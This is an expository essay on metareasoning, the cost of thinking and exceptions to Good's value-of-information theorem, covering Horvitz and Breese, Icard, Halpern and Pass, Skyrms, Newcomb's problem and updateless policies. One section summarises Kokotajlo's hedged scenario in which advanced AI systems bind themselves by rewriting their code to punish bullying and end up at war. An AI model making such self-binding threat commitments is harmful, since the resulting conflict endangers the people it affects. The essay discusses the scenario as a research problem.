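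Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include the cost of the top level instead of ignoring it. In their simplest model, an agent improves an answer until it stops and acts, as a doctor might refine a diagnosis while the patient's condition gets worse. The utility of thinking for $t$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-kt} - c\,(t + t_{mm}).$$

The quality of the answer rises from 0 towards 1 at a rate that depends on $k$, and each second of delay lowers the net value by $c$. The term $t_{mm}$ is the time the agent needs to calculate when to stop. It is constant because the best $t$ comes from a short formula, $\ln(k/c)/k$. Horvitz and Breese set $k$ to 0.1 and $t_{mm}$ to a hundredth of a second.

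| Cost of delay per second | Best thinking time | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9.16 seconds | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.23 seconds | 0.02 |

If the penalty for delay doubled and the agent kept thinking for 9.16 seconds, its utility would be about −0.13. Recalculating the stopping time therefore gains about 0.15, and the time spent on the calculation reduces utility by only 0.0008.

The calculation isn't always worthwhile. If the agent loses 0.099 per second of delay, it should think for a tenth of a second, which gains 0.00005, but calculating how long to think loses about 0.001, so it would have been better to act immediately. Still, the agent can never lose more than $c \times t_{mm}$ by doing the calculation. This partly answers Icard's objection, because an agent doesn't have to know whether the top level is worthwhile in each case if it knows that the loss is always small.

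The levels below the top may take a lot of time. Horvitz and Breese also consider agents that can spend time planning how to solve a problem so that they solve it faster. Suppose $k$ starts at 0.1, each second of planning adds 0.1 to it, and the agent needs an answer that is 90% as good as a perfect one. Without planning, this takes 23 seconds. The fastest method is to plan for 3.8 seconds and then work for 4.8, a total of 8.6. (These figures follow from the condition that Horvitz and Breese give for the optimum, but their printed solution for this case contains an algebraic error.) Planning takes almost half of the total, which is too much to ignore. But if each second of planning added less than about 0.0043 to $k$, the agent should not plan.

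The formulas are quick to use because Horvitz and Breese derived them beforehand and assumed that the agent knows how fast its answers improve. An agent that had to derive the formulas, or measure its own rate of improvement, would have a much larger $t_{mm}$.

### Paying to choose how long to think

Icard tested whether agents could gain overall by first using a little computation to choose roughly how long to think. His simulated agents faced random decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 100. Each agent had a probabilistic model of five related facts and could sample from it, which amounts to imagining possible situations one at a time. It then chose the act that did best on average in those situations. Each sample reduced its payoff by an amount that varied between problems and averaged 1.5.

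Seven of the agents each drew a fixed number of samples. An eighth, the metareasoner, first looked at the price of a sample and then chose its number of samples from a short list.

| Price of a sample | Samples drawn |
|---|---|
| Over 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 9 |
| Under 0.5 | 15 |

Icard counted the metareasoner's use of this list as one extra sample, which he considered a harsh penalty for such a simple rule. The results are averages over 100,000 runs.

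| Agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always 1 sample | 65.6 |
| Always 2 samples | 67.4 |
| Always 3 samples | 67.4 |
| Always 4 samples | 66.8 |
| Always 5 samples | 65.9 |
| Always 7 samples | 63.5 |
| Always 9 samples | 61.1 |
| Metareasoner | 68.5 |

When consulting the list was free, the metareasoner averaged 70.6. It could therefore have paid up to about 3.2 for each consultation and still matched the best of the other agents. (The charge lowered its average by 2.1, although the average price of a sample was only 1.5, so the two sets of runs don't quite fit together.)

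The metareasoner uses thresholds that Icard chose and does not calculate the value of a sample. He did not count the work of choosing the thresholds as part of the metareasoner's work. The rule also would not help with any other kind of problem. Icard mentions a similar program by Lagoudakis and colleagues (2001), which uses a list's length to pick one of three sorting methods. The program is faster than any of the three alone, but it can't use new information about how fast each method is.

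### A reflex that says "think" or "act"

The metareasoner has only one level above its ordinary thinking. People can also ask whether they are thinking about a problem in the right way, and whether that question is worth their time. Icard proposes a design that allows any number of levels.

1. Before each step, a monitor checks a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake and how much time is left. It gives one of two answers, "think" or "act".
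2. If the answer is "act", the agent does whatever currently seems best.
3. If the answer is "think", the agent asks itself a question. This may be about the world, such as how heavy the traffic will be, or about its own thinking, such as how to settle an earlier question.
4. When the agent has an answer, even if it is only "I'm not sure", the monitor runs again.

This reply holds the monitor fixed. It runs automatically, so the agent never decides whether to use it, and it is too simple to count as deliberation. Like Ryle, Icard rejects the claim that every rational act needs earlier deliberation. The monitor can work well or badly, but its results can be sensible without the agent having chosen it.

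The monitor determines whether the agent thinks, but the agent still has to pick a question to think about. If picking one rationally required deliberation, the regress would start again. Icard suggests that the agent could sometimes use the value of information to compare questions, but he leaves open how it would come up with them. A working version would probably need a second reflex for this, such as starting with whatever question comes to mind.

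The monitor also reduces the agent's payoff at every step. If each reduction is 0.1, twenty steps of thought lower the payoff by an extra 2. Icard expects the design to perform well but leaves testing it to later work. His sampling simulation shows that a rule that lowers the payoff only slightly can be worth using when an agent applies it once per decision. It doesn't test a rule that runs before every step, or an agent that can move up and down between levels.

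### Leaving the choice to a designer

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's 1995 reply moves the problem from the agent to its designer. The designer looks for a program with bounded optimality, meaning that no other program the same machine can run would do better, on average, in a given class of environments. The agent just runs that program, which may contain several levels of metareasoning or none. Every step takes machine time, so a program that spends too long deciding how to think will do worse than a simpler one.

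Another of Icard's simulations shows that which program is best depends on the environment. The programs saw a series of objects and then guessed a hidden feature of a new one, earning 1 for a correct guess. One program used a look-up table, guessing from past frequencies if it had seen an object of the same kind and at random otherwise. A more elaborate program tracked ten possible ways of sorting the objects into groups.

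| Objects seen first | Look-up table | Ten groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.561 | 0.608 |
| 30 | 0.654 | 0.662 |

These figures ignore any payoff lost to computation. If the more elaborate program's extra work reduced its payoff by 0.02, it would still do better than the look-up table after three objects, but worse after thirty. The best program for an agent may therefore be one that does very little reasoning.

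This reply leaves out the designer's own thinking. Designers also have limited time, and the definition doesn't specify how long they should search for a better program. But a designer can spread that time over many decisions. A thousand hours of work on a program that makes a million decisions comes to 3.6 seconds per decision. The reply is therefore more convincing for a chess program than for a person who faces a difficult choice once.

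Finding the best program is also very hard unless the task is small. Icard cites Russell and Subramanian's work as a case where it was possible, but thinks that in more complicated settings the definition mainly describes what programmers aim for.

### Choosing a machine instead of an act

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass put the choice of program back inside the theory of choice. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), their agent chooses a Turing machine, whose output is the act. The expected utility of a machine $M$ is

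$$\sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\; t,\; O(M,s,t),\; C(M,s,t)\big).$$

- $s$ is the state of the world.
- $t$ is the information that the machine receives as input.
- $O(M,s,t)$ is what the agent thinks $M$ will output in that state.
- $C(M,s,t)$ is the complexity of $M$. This is usually its running time, but it can also stand for the memory it uses or the difficulty of finding it.
- $u$ is the agent's utility, which depends on both the output and the complexity.

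*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes an agent that must say whether a random odd number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. If computation were free, the agent should always work out the answer. The table adds some possible machines for numbers of about 12 digits, with invented running costs.

| Machine | Credence that its answer is correct | Running cost | Expected utility |
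|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "pass" | | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always say "not prime" | 0.93 | 0 | −68.14 |
| Quick test | 0.9995 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Exact test | 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The agent should use the quick test. For much longer numbers, both tests might cost more than $1 to run, and it should pass.

The framework can also explain some habits that look irrational. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones less often than new staff did. If comparing the plans takes a professor time and effort that she values at 5, and she expects to gain only 3 by finding a better one, she should keep her current plan. A new colleague has no plan to fall back on, so the comparison may be worthwhile for him.

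Halpern and Pass use the framework to define the value of computational information as the amount by which a piece of information raises the expected utility of the best available machine. Their example is a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits cuts the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. The usual calculation gives those digits no value, because they provide no information about the secret.

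In the formal version, opening the safe is worth 10, and computation carries no penalty for the first million or so steps, after which the penalty is 10. Suppose each attempt takes one step. Without the hint, the agent can try only about a millionth of the combinations before the penalty applies, for an expected payoff of about 0.00001. Trying them all would incur a penalty equal to the prize. With the hint, it can try every remaining combination without penalty and is sure to get 10, so the hint is worth almost 10.

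This reply takes the choice of machine as given. Halpern and Pass do not count the effort an agent spends working out which machine is best, which they consider appropriate when agents have enough experience of how the machines behave. They do count any metareasoning inside a machine towards its running time. Bounded optimality likewise counts the computation a program does but not the work of choosing the program, though there a designer makes the choice rather than the agent.

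### What the agent thinks its machines will do

Schwarz suspected that models like this miss the main difficulty, because they mention only briefly that the agent is uncertain what its machines will output. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain why the agent has to be uncertain. Suppose it already has the number when it chooses a machine. If the number is prime, the best machine immediately prints "prime" and stops; otherwise, the best machine immediately prints "not prime" and stops. An agent that knew which of these was best would never need to run a test.

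The function $O$ therefore describes what the agent thinks a machine will output, and in some states the agent is wrong about mathematics. For example, a composite number counts as prime in one state, and in another a machine stops after a certain number of steps when it would really run longer. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these are impossible worlds, like the nine worlds with the wrong digit of pi.

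So the model includes the uncertainty but takes the agent's credences about these worlds as given. The best choice in the table above depends on the credence of 0.9995 in the quick test. If it were 0.999, the quick test would be worth 0.90 and the agent should use the exact test instead. An agent could base this credence on the test's past record. Without such a record, the framework does not show which credence is reasonable, and Schwarz's complaint is fair to that extent.

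### How hard perfect metareasoning is

All of these replies leave the agent or its designer something to optimise, and that optimisation may be harder than the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm study three cases in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*.

In the first, an agent divides its time among several problems and knows exactly how much each hour on each problem would gain. The example is a newspaper company that plans delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, the company should spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, saving 4. The extra hour changes the entire schedule because work on the third city produces savings only after several hours.

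Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They do this by showing that scheduling can be as hard as choosing which items to pack in a bag of limited size. The problem becomes easy if the returns on every task diminish from the start, because the agent can always give the next minute to the task that gains most from it. But many algorithms need a setup phase before they produce any improvement.

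In the second case, the agent must choose one act but can test some of the acts first. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig at all, and has time for only two tests. The best plan is to test for silver, then test for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Finding the best first test is NP-hard, even when the agent can test each act only once and every act turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

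In the third case, an agent can run tests to find out what state the world is in. A robot at the edge of a floor must decide whether the gap in front of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. A wrong guess would destroy it, so it must be certain before trying to cross. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a "yes" would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening. This test can never identify the gap by itself, but it shows which test to do next. This two-test plan is worth 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests.

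This third problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Some of those problems are probably much harder than the NP-complete ones. Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard their results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern perfect solutions to the hardest cases, and an approximate method may still do well on ordinary ones.

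Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning, so the extra difficulty grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In their model, an agent has one planning program, and at each moment it either runs the program for another step or takes the action the program currently recommends. The world keeps changing while the agent thinks, as it does for a drone that has to stay in the air.

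The proof describes a method for finding the best policy:

1. Run the planning program to the end and record every internal state it passes through.
2. Pair each of these with each state of the world. A program with a million steps and a world with a thousand states give a billion pairs.
3. Treat the pairs as the states of a larger planning problem in which the agent chooses whether to think or act, and solve that problem.

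The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Lin and colleagues compare the time metareasoning takes with the time needed to run a given planner to the end. If the planner takes a thousand years, a method that takes only moderately longer is still useless. Their agent also has one line of thought and decides only when to pause it, while Conitzer and Sandholm's agents choose among many computations, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Most of the difficulty comes from choosing what to think about, which Icard's monitor leaves open.

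Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" even in their own model. Their method may have to solve the original problem before it can work out whether thinking about it is worthwhile. It also requires the agent to know in advance what every step of its planner will do. Because metareasoning takes longer than planning, the agent has to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress again.

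They therefore fall back on a myopic estimate of the value of one more round of planning. Their agent bases this estimate on upper and lower limits that the planner already calculates, so it needs no training or earlier experience of similar problems. In simulations, the method did best on problems where good decisions about when to think could make a large difference.

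## When free information or free thought does harm

In the examples so far, tests and calculations did harm only by using up time, money or some other resource. Good's theorem seems to guarantee that an agent has no reason to refuse free tests or calculations, but it also assumes that the agent will reason well afterwards, that its acts are not evidence about the state of the world, and that nobody else responds to what it learns. If any of these assumptions is false, the agent may be right to refuse free information.

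### A later self that misreads the test

Skyrms imagines a prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan. The prisoner firmly believes that Khan is about to put a mindworm into his brain, which will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.

Suppose the prisoner faces the earlier choice between a safe act worth 50 and a risky act that pays 100 with probability 0.4. He can first take the free test that is right 80% of the time. After a favourable result, he will think the risky act would probably fail and take the safe one. After an unfavourable result, he will think the risky act would probably succeed and take it. The table shows how much each act contributes to expected utility under each result, and the totals for an ordinary agent and the prisoner.

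| Result | Risky act | Safe act | Ordinary agent | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 32 | 22 | 32 | 22 |
| Unfavourable | 8 | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 |

The test raises an ordinary agent's expected utility from 50 to 60 but lowers the prisoner's to 30, so he should refuse it and take the safe act now. Good's proof relies on an agent always being able to ignore what it learns. The prisoner can't rely on this, because when he chooses, he will no longer have his present opinion of what the result means.

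Bad choices do the same damage as bad updating. Skyrms also describes a compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the act with the lowest expected utility, and he too would end up with 30. In another of Skyrms's examples, the test ruins the thing it tests. The comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry, and he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

### Principle M

Skyrms gives a condition, principle M, for when an agent regards a coming change in its credences as learning. The agent's present credence in a claim, given what its later credence will be, must equal that later credence:

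$$\Pr(q \mid \mathrm{Pr}_f = p^*) = p^*(q)$$

Here $q$ is any claim, $\Pr$ is the agent's present credences, $\mathrm{Pr}_f$ is its later credences, whatever they turn out to be, and $p^*$ is one set of credences it might have later.

The prisoner violates this condition. His later credence in success will be 0.73 only if the test is unfavourable, but his present credence in success given an unfavourable test is 0.14.

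Updating by Bayes' theorem always satisfies M, but Skyrms shows that M is enough for Good's theorem even if the agent updates in some other way. If M holds, an agent's present credence is the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by their probabilities. Its present estimate of an act's value, conditional on its later making a particular estimate, also equals that later estimate. The graphical argument for Good's theorem uses only these two facts.

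The argument holds whatever changes the credences, whether a clear observation, a glimpse in poor light that makes a claim only more probable, or thought alone. Suppose a chess player has credence 0.4 that a sacrifice will win. The sacrifice is worth 100 to him if it wins and nothing if it fails, and a quiet move is worth 50. He expects that free thinking time will leave his credence at either 0.7 or 0.2. By M, these must average 0.4, so the chance of reaching 0.7 must be 40%. He would sacrifice at 0.7 and play the quiet move at 0.2, so thinking first is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58, compared with 50 for moving at once.

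M also implies that thinking is useful only if its result is uncertain. If the player were sure he would end up with a credence of 0.7, his credence would already have to be 0.7. He can gain from thinking only because he is not logically omniscient. M does not determine which credences he should start with.

Skyrms defends M using a Dutch book with bets at two different times. Before the test, a bookmaker makes two bets with the prisoner about a ticket that pays 100 if the risky act would succeed.

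- If the prisoner's later credence is 0.73, he sells the ticket for 15. After the test he will gladly buy it back for 72.
- If his later credence is 0.14, he buys the ticket for 72. After the test he will gladly sell it back for 15.

He thinks each deal is slightly favourable when he makes it, but he loses 57 in either case. Skyrms shows that an agent is safe from such books exactly when it satisfies M, at least if there are only finitely many sets of credences it might come to have.

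This is weak evidence that someone who violates M is irrational. The prisoner is right to distrust his later credences, and he would be foolish to adopt them now to avoid losing bets. Ulysses is in the same position, since he expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. In Skyrms's telling, he arranges not to hear the song and, in case that fails, to be unable to act on it. A violation of M shows that an agent's credences at two times don't fit together, but the fault may lie entirely with the later ones.

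### Trusting credences without copying them

M is also stronger than it needs to be. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent should defer to an expert, which can be another person or the agent's own later self. It calls an expert modest if the expert is not certain that its own opinions are the right ones to defer to. A later self is modest if it is unsure what its own credences are. M belongs to a family of principles called Reflection, which no agent can satisfy if it thinks the expert might be modest.

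Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that the risky act will succeed, so the act is worth 50, the same as the safe act. The agent can let one of two later selves choose between the two acts.

| | If the act would succeed | If it would fail | Expected utility of letting it choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First later self's credence in success | 0.9 | 0.2 | 75 |
| Second later self's credence in success | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 |

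The first later self always chooses correctly, but it violates M. Its credence in success is 0.9 only if the act would succeed, so the agent should now be certain of success conditional on the later self having that credence. The later self is not certain, because it doesn't know that its own credence is 0.9.

The second later self always chooses wrongly, even though its average credence equals the agent's present credence of 0.5. So a matching average is not enough to make later credences useful. It isn't necessary either, since the first later self's credences are useful but average 0.55.

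Under a popular repair to Reflection, the agent should adopt the credence that the expert would have after learning its own credences. This repair allows modesty, but the second later self also satisfies it. If that later self learned that its credence was 0.2, it would infer that the act would succeed, and the agent would agree. But the later self does not learn its credence before it chooses.

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition that separates the two cases. An agent totally trusts an expert if, for every uncertain quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

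$$E[X \mid E_f(X) \ge t] \ge t.$$

Here $E$ is the agent's present expectation, and $E_f(X)$ is the expert's estimate of $X$, whatever that estimate turns out to be. If the agent learned only that the expert's estimate was at least $t$, its own estimate would be at least $t$ too.

They prove that an agent totally trusts an expert exactly when it expects to do at least as well in every decision by letting the expert's credences decide. A choice between a gamble $X$ and a sure payment of $t$ shows why trust and delegation are connected. The expert takes the gamble when its estimate of $X$ is at least $t$. If the agent totally trusts the expert, its own estimate of $X$ given that fact is also at least $t$, so it expects delegating to be at least as good as always taking the payment. Total trust also implies that the agent's estimate would be at most $t$ if it learned that the expert's was, so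 it expects delegating to be at least as good as always taking the gamble.

Trusting the expert's credences in individual claims is not enough, although Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be. In a counterexample, an agent has credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three states, and a gamble pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The agent trusts the expert about every claim, even conditionally on other claims. But whichever state is actual, the expert expects a profit from the gamble and takes it, while the agent expects to lose 0.26.

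Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on any reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues proved this for measures that score one estimate at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

Most experts are reliable only on some topics, and an agent can trust them on just those topics. *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose forecasts of rain are slightly off.

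| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

A client who knows all this, and whose own credence in rain is 40%, should let Alice decide any bet on rain rather than decide without her. But the client could do better by hearing Alice's forecast and then deciding for herself. Suppose the choice is between a sure 72 and a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. If the client chooses without Alice, the choice is worth 72. If Alice chooses, she takes the ticket whenever her credence is 75% or more, and the choice is worth 73.2. If the client chooses after hearing the forecast, she takes the ticket only when Alice is certain of rain, and the choice is worth 73.9. Likewise, an agent can trust its later self with a decision while knowing of a bias that its later self will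 not correct.

### Finding out what one wants

The theorem and its extensions concern beliefs, but people can also be unsure how much they value something. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an agent that thinks about an act in more detail and finds that the act contains several different acts, which the agent may value differently.

Suppose a traveller values a trip to the coast at 60 and staying at home at 50. She hasn't considered whether she would prefer a quiet village or a busy resort, and if she books "the coast" she is equally likely to end up in either. She expects that, on reflection, she will value one at 75 and the other at 45, but she can't yet tell which will be which. If she reflects and then books the one she prefers, she expects a value of 75 instead of 60.

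London and Mohseni prove that refining one of the agent's best acts in this way always has positive expected value under four conditions.

- The agent's present valuation of the act equals the average valuation it expects to have after reflection.
- The agent is uncertain how the more detailed acts will compare. Formally, it gives some probability to every range of possible valuations, and none to an exact tie.
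- Deciding to reflect is not in itself evidence about anything relevant.
- Reflection is free.

If each round of reflection lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the round before, the agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as that loss. Reflection may also remove a dilemma. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might find a way of telling the truth that is kinder than the lie she was considering, so she doesn't have to decide how much each value matters. London and Mohseni prove only that this can happen, if she thinks there is some chance that such an act exists.

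Free evidence can be worth nothing, but under these conditions refinement always has some value because it gives the agent new options as well as new opinions. If a tour company decided where on the coast to send the traveller, she would gain nothing by working out which place she preferred.

The first condition is also weaker than M, since it only requires valuations to match on average. Suppose the traveller expects glossy brochures to distort her reflection, so that whichever place she comes to value at 75 is worth only 45 by her present standards. Her valuations still match on average, and the theorem still implies a gain, because it measures the outcome by her valuations after reflection. By her present standards, reflecting would lower her expected utility from 60 to 45. A traveller who regards her later valuations as better informed needs something like total trust in them, as she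 would for beliefs.

### Refusing to look in the box

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. If a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it has already put 1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it has left that box empty. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

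Evidential and causal decision theory, the two main schools of decision theory, disagree about this case. As the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* explains, both use the same formula for expected utility but differ on how to describe the states in it. Evidential decision theory requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, while causal decision theory requires states that the act cannot influence. An evidential reasoner judges an act by how good the news of her choosing it would be, while a causal reasoner judges it by what it would bring about.

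The evidential reasoner treats taking one box as strong evidence that the million is there. She values taking one box at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one box.

Suppose the predictor lets her look inside the opaque box first, for free, and its predictions are just as accurate for people who look. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both gets her 1,000 more, so she will take both. But the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. If she looks, she expects 11,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 not to look. Skyrms uses a similar example to show that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory.

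A causal reasoner would take both boxes anyway. Let $q$ be her credence that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000$q$, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever $q$ is. Looking can't change what she does, so its value is zero. More generally, Skyrms shows that the theorem holds in causal decision theory if the information changes neither how good the outcomes are nor the chance of each outcome given the act and the state.

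Causal theorists regard the refusal to look as a serious fault in the evidential theory. The evidential reasoner would give up almost a million to avoid seeing a fact that is already settled. She knows that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise her to take both boxes whatever it contained. Evidential theorists point out that Good's theorem holds for the causal reasoner, but she still expects only 11,000 because she knows that the predictor has probably foreseen her choice. People who take one box usually leave with a million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor offers more money to people who choose badly, so their wealth is no sign that they chose well.

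The evidential reasoner can also explain that looking harms her by leading her to take both boxes. Before looking, she would rather be someone who looks and still takes only one. Like the prisoner with the mindworm, she expects to choose badly by her present standards, although her credences will be perfectly accurate. But in defending herself this way, she concedes that following evidential decision theory will later lead her to a choice she already wants to avoid.

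The two theories do agree when the predictor has not yet made its prediction. An agent can then influence what the predictor does by training herself to take only one box, so even a causal reasoner should do this if she can.

### Deliberation that goes round in circles

An agent can get evidence about what a predictor has done without looking in the box, by noticing which choice it is leaning towards. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells tried to use this to reconcile evidential decision theory with taking both boxes. An evidential reasoner who is about to take one box knows that she is, so actually taking it might give her no further evidence about what is in the box. If she recalculated at that point, she would take both. Skyrms replies that she must first decide whether to recalculate, and by her own theory recalculating could be as harmful as looking in the box.

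The causal reasoner has no such reason to avoid the evidence, but using it can leave her unable to choose. In an example Skyrms discusses, a demon predicts which of two boxes a player will take and puts money in the other one. Box A contains 1,000 if the demon predicts B, and box B contains 1,100 if the demon predicts A. A player who leans towards B realises that the money is probably in A. When he turns to A, he realises that it is probably in B, and so on. If he never decides, he gets nothing. If he starts out thinking that the two predictions are equally likely and immediately takes B, he expects 550.

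Skyrms regards this as a misuse of Good's theorem. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning more, but this player may never get to choose. For the same reason, an agent can't infer from the theorem that it should take in free information whenever it is available. If more were always available, the agent would never act. The agent has to evaluate a whole way of deliberating, including the chance that the deliberation doesn't end in a choice.

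M helps a little with designing a better way of deliberating. A player who might still change his mind shouldn't be certain that he will take B, so he should move only part of the way towards whichever box looks better. If he believes the demon completely and his credence about her prediction follows his own inclination, the two boxes look equally good, at about 524 each, when his credence that he will take A is about 0.48. He could set a time limit and choose at random, taking A with probability of about 0.48. But in one version of the story, the demon boils in oil anyone who randomises, and in that case he should just pick a box at the start.

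### When finding out means giving in

The demon made her prediction before the player started thinking, but she based it on how he would think. Such dependence is common between people who can anticipate each other. Information may then hurt even an agent that reasons perfectly, because others act differently when they expect it to be informed.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes a contest between agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. The advantage depends on whether an agent has learned about the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, not on which agent committed earlier in time.

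The following example shows when learning does harm. Two agents each demand a share of 100, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. One of them, the planner, intends to demand 50 but could first work out what her rival will demand.

- If the rival has fixed a demand of 90 regardless of what she does, finding this out is worth 10 to her. She can accept the remaining 10, whereas demanding 50 would get her nothing.
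- If the rival demands 90 from people who he expects will work out his demand, and 50 from everyone else, finding out is a mistake. She gets 10 when she could have had 50.

In the second case, the planner calculates correctly and makes the best choice given the result. The calculation harms her because the rival has anticipated it. His demand, the state of the world that matters to her, therefore depends on whether she calculates. Icard notes a similar exception to Good's theorem for games in which everyone knows that a player has obtained some information.

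Agents in this position have a reason to commit before they think about each other, but they may commit to something stupid. If the planner and her rival each commit to demanding 90 before thinking about the other, both get nothing. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each later regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war. Both would have benefited from more thought, but each had a reason to stop thinking before the other did.

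Kokotajlo calls these claims vague and weakly held. He considers the objection that humans rarely carry out threats that would also hurt themselves, partly because a person who gives in to one bully will attract others. He replies that an AI system may be able to make a binding commitment just by changing its code, and may care less about its reputation. Reputation probably protects people who deal with one another repeatedly, but it offers little protection in a single encounter with very high stakes.

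Another response is to commit before modelling the other agent, so that a would-be bully has nothing to influence. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed this in April 2025 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Two commitments made this way may also still be incompatible.

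Reflecting on one's own values may be safer in such conflicts than predicting a rival. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. They think the conflict is zero-sum, so that one's gain is the other's loss, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. London and Mohseni prove that if one player in a simple zero-sum game refines an act, both players' expected payoffs rise at the equilibrium that is best for their joint welfare. The proof assumes that the refinement changes the two players' payoffs independently, which isn't true of games like chess, where the rules make one side's win the other's loss. It also doesn't show that the players will reach this equilibrium, and in a commitment race they might well not.

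### A predictor's bet on a digit of pi

A private calculation can have the same effect, as in a bet on a digit of pi. A reliable predictor has computed a distant digit that the agent hasn't. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. This bet is a version of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that usually involves a coin toss.

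Before computing anything, the agent has credence 0.5 that the digit is odd. A policy of paying is therefore worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.

Suppose instead that the agent computes the digit first, for free, and then does whatever looks best. If the digit is odd, paying would lose it 100, so it refuses. The predictor knows the agent would refuse, so it pays nothing when the digit is even. The agent gets nothing in either case, so computing the digit first has lowered its expected payoff by 4,950.

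The calculation is correct, and M holds for the change in the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The theorem fails because the payment for an even digit depends on what the agent would have done after finding an odd one. Good's formulas can't represent this, since in them the utility of each act in a given state doesn't depend on what the agent would do in another state.

With a coin, the predictor's task is clear, because the coin could have landed the other way. But if a digit of pi is even, no consistent world exists in which it is odd, and the predictor must still work out what the agent would have done on finding that the digit was odd. It might run the agent's program with a false report of the digit, but the answer could depend on how much arithmetic the program does to check the report.

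### Choosing policies before thinking

One proposal is that an agent should choose a policy before it observes or computes anything relevant. A policy specifies what to do after each thing the agent might learn. The agent picks the policy that is best by its early credences, and follows it even if the required act looks bad once the agent has learned more. Such agents are called updateless because they don't re-evaluate their policy by their updated credences.

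In the bet on pi, an updateless agent pays 100 when the digit is odd, so it gets the full 4,950 in expectation. In Newcomb's problem with a free look, it can adopt the policy of taking only the opaque box whatever it sees, which is worth 990,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate about people with this policy. But one time in a hundred, the agent must do something that looks absurd and take only the opaque box after seeing that it is empty, leaving 1,000 behind.

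If predictors respond only to an agent's policy, this proposal also restores the idea behind Good's theorem. Information can't lower the value of the best policy, because the agent can always plan to ignore what it learns. Information can still do harm if others respond to the learning itself, for example if the predictor pays only agents that have never computed the digit.

However, an agent has to think to choose a policy. To arrive at 4,950, it must do some arithmetic, judge how reliable the predictor is and estimate how likely the digit is to be odd. That estimate is not simple, because if the predictor offers the bet only on digits it knows to be odd, an agent with a policy of paying loses 100 every time. The agent must therefore think about how the predictor chose the digit, but not so much that it works out the digit.

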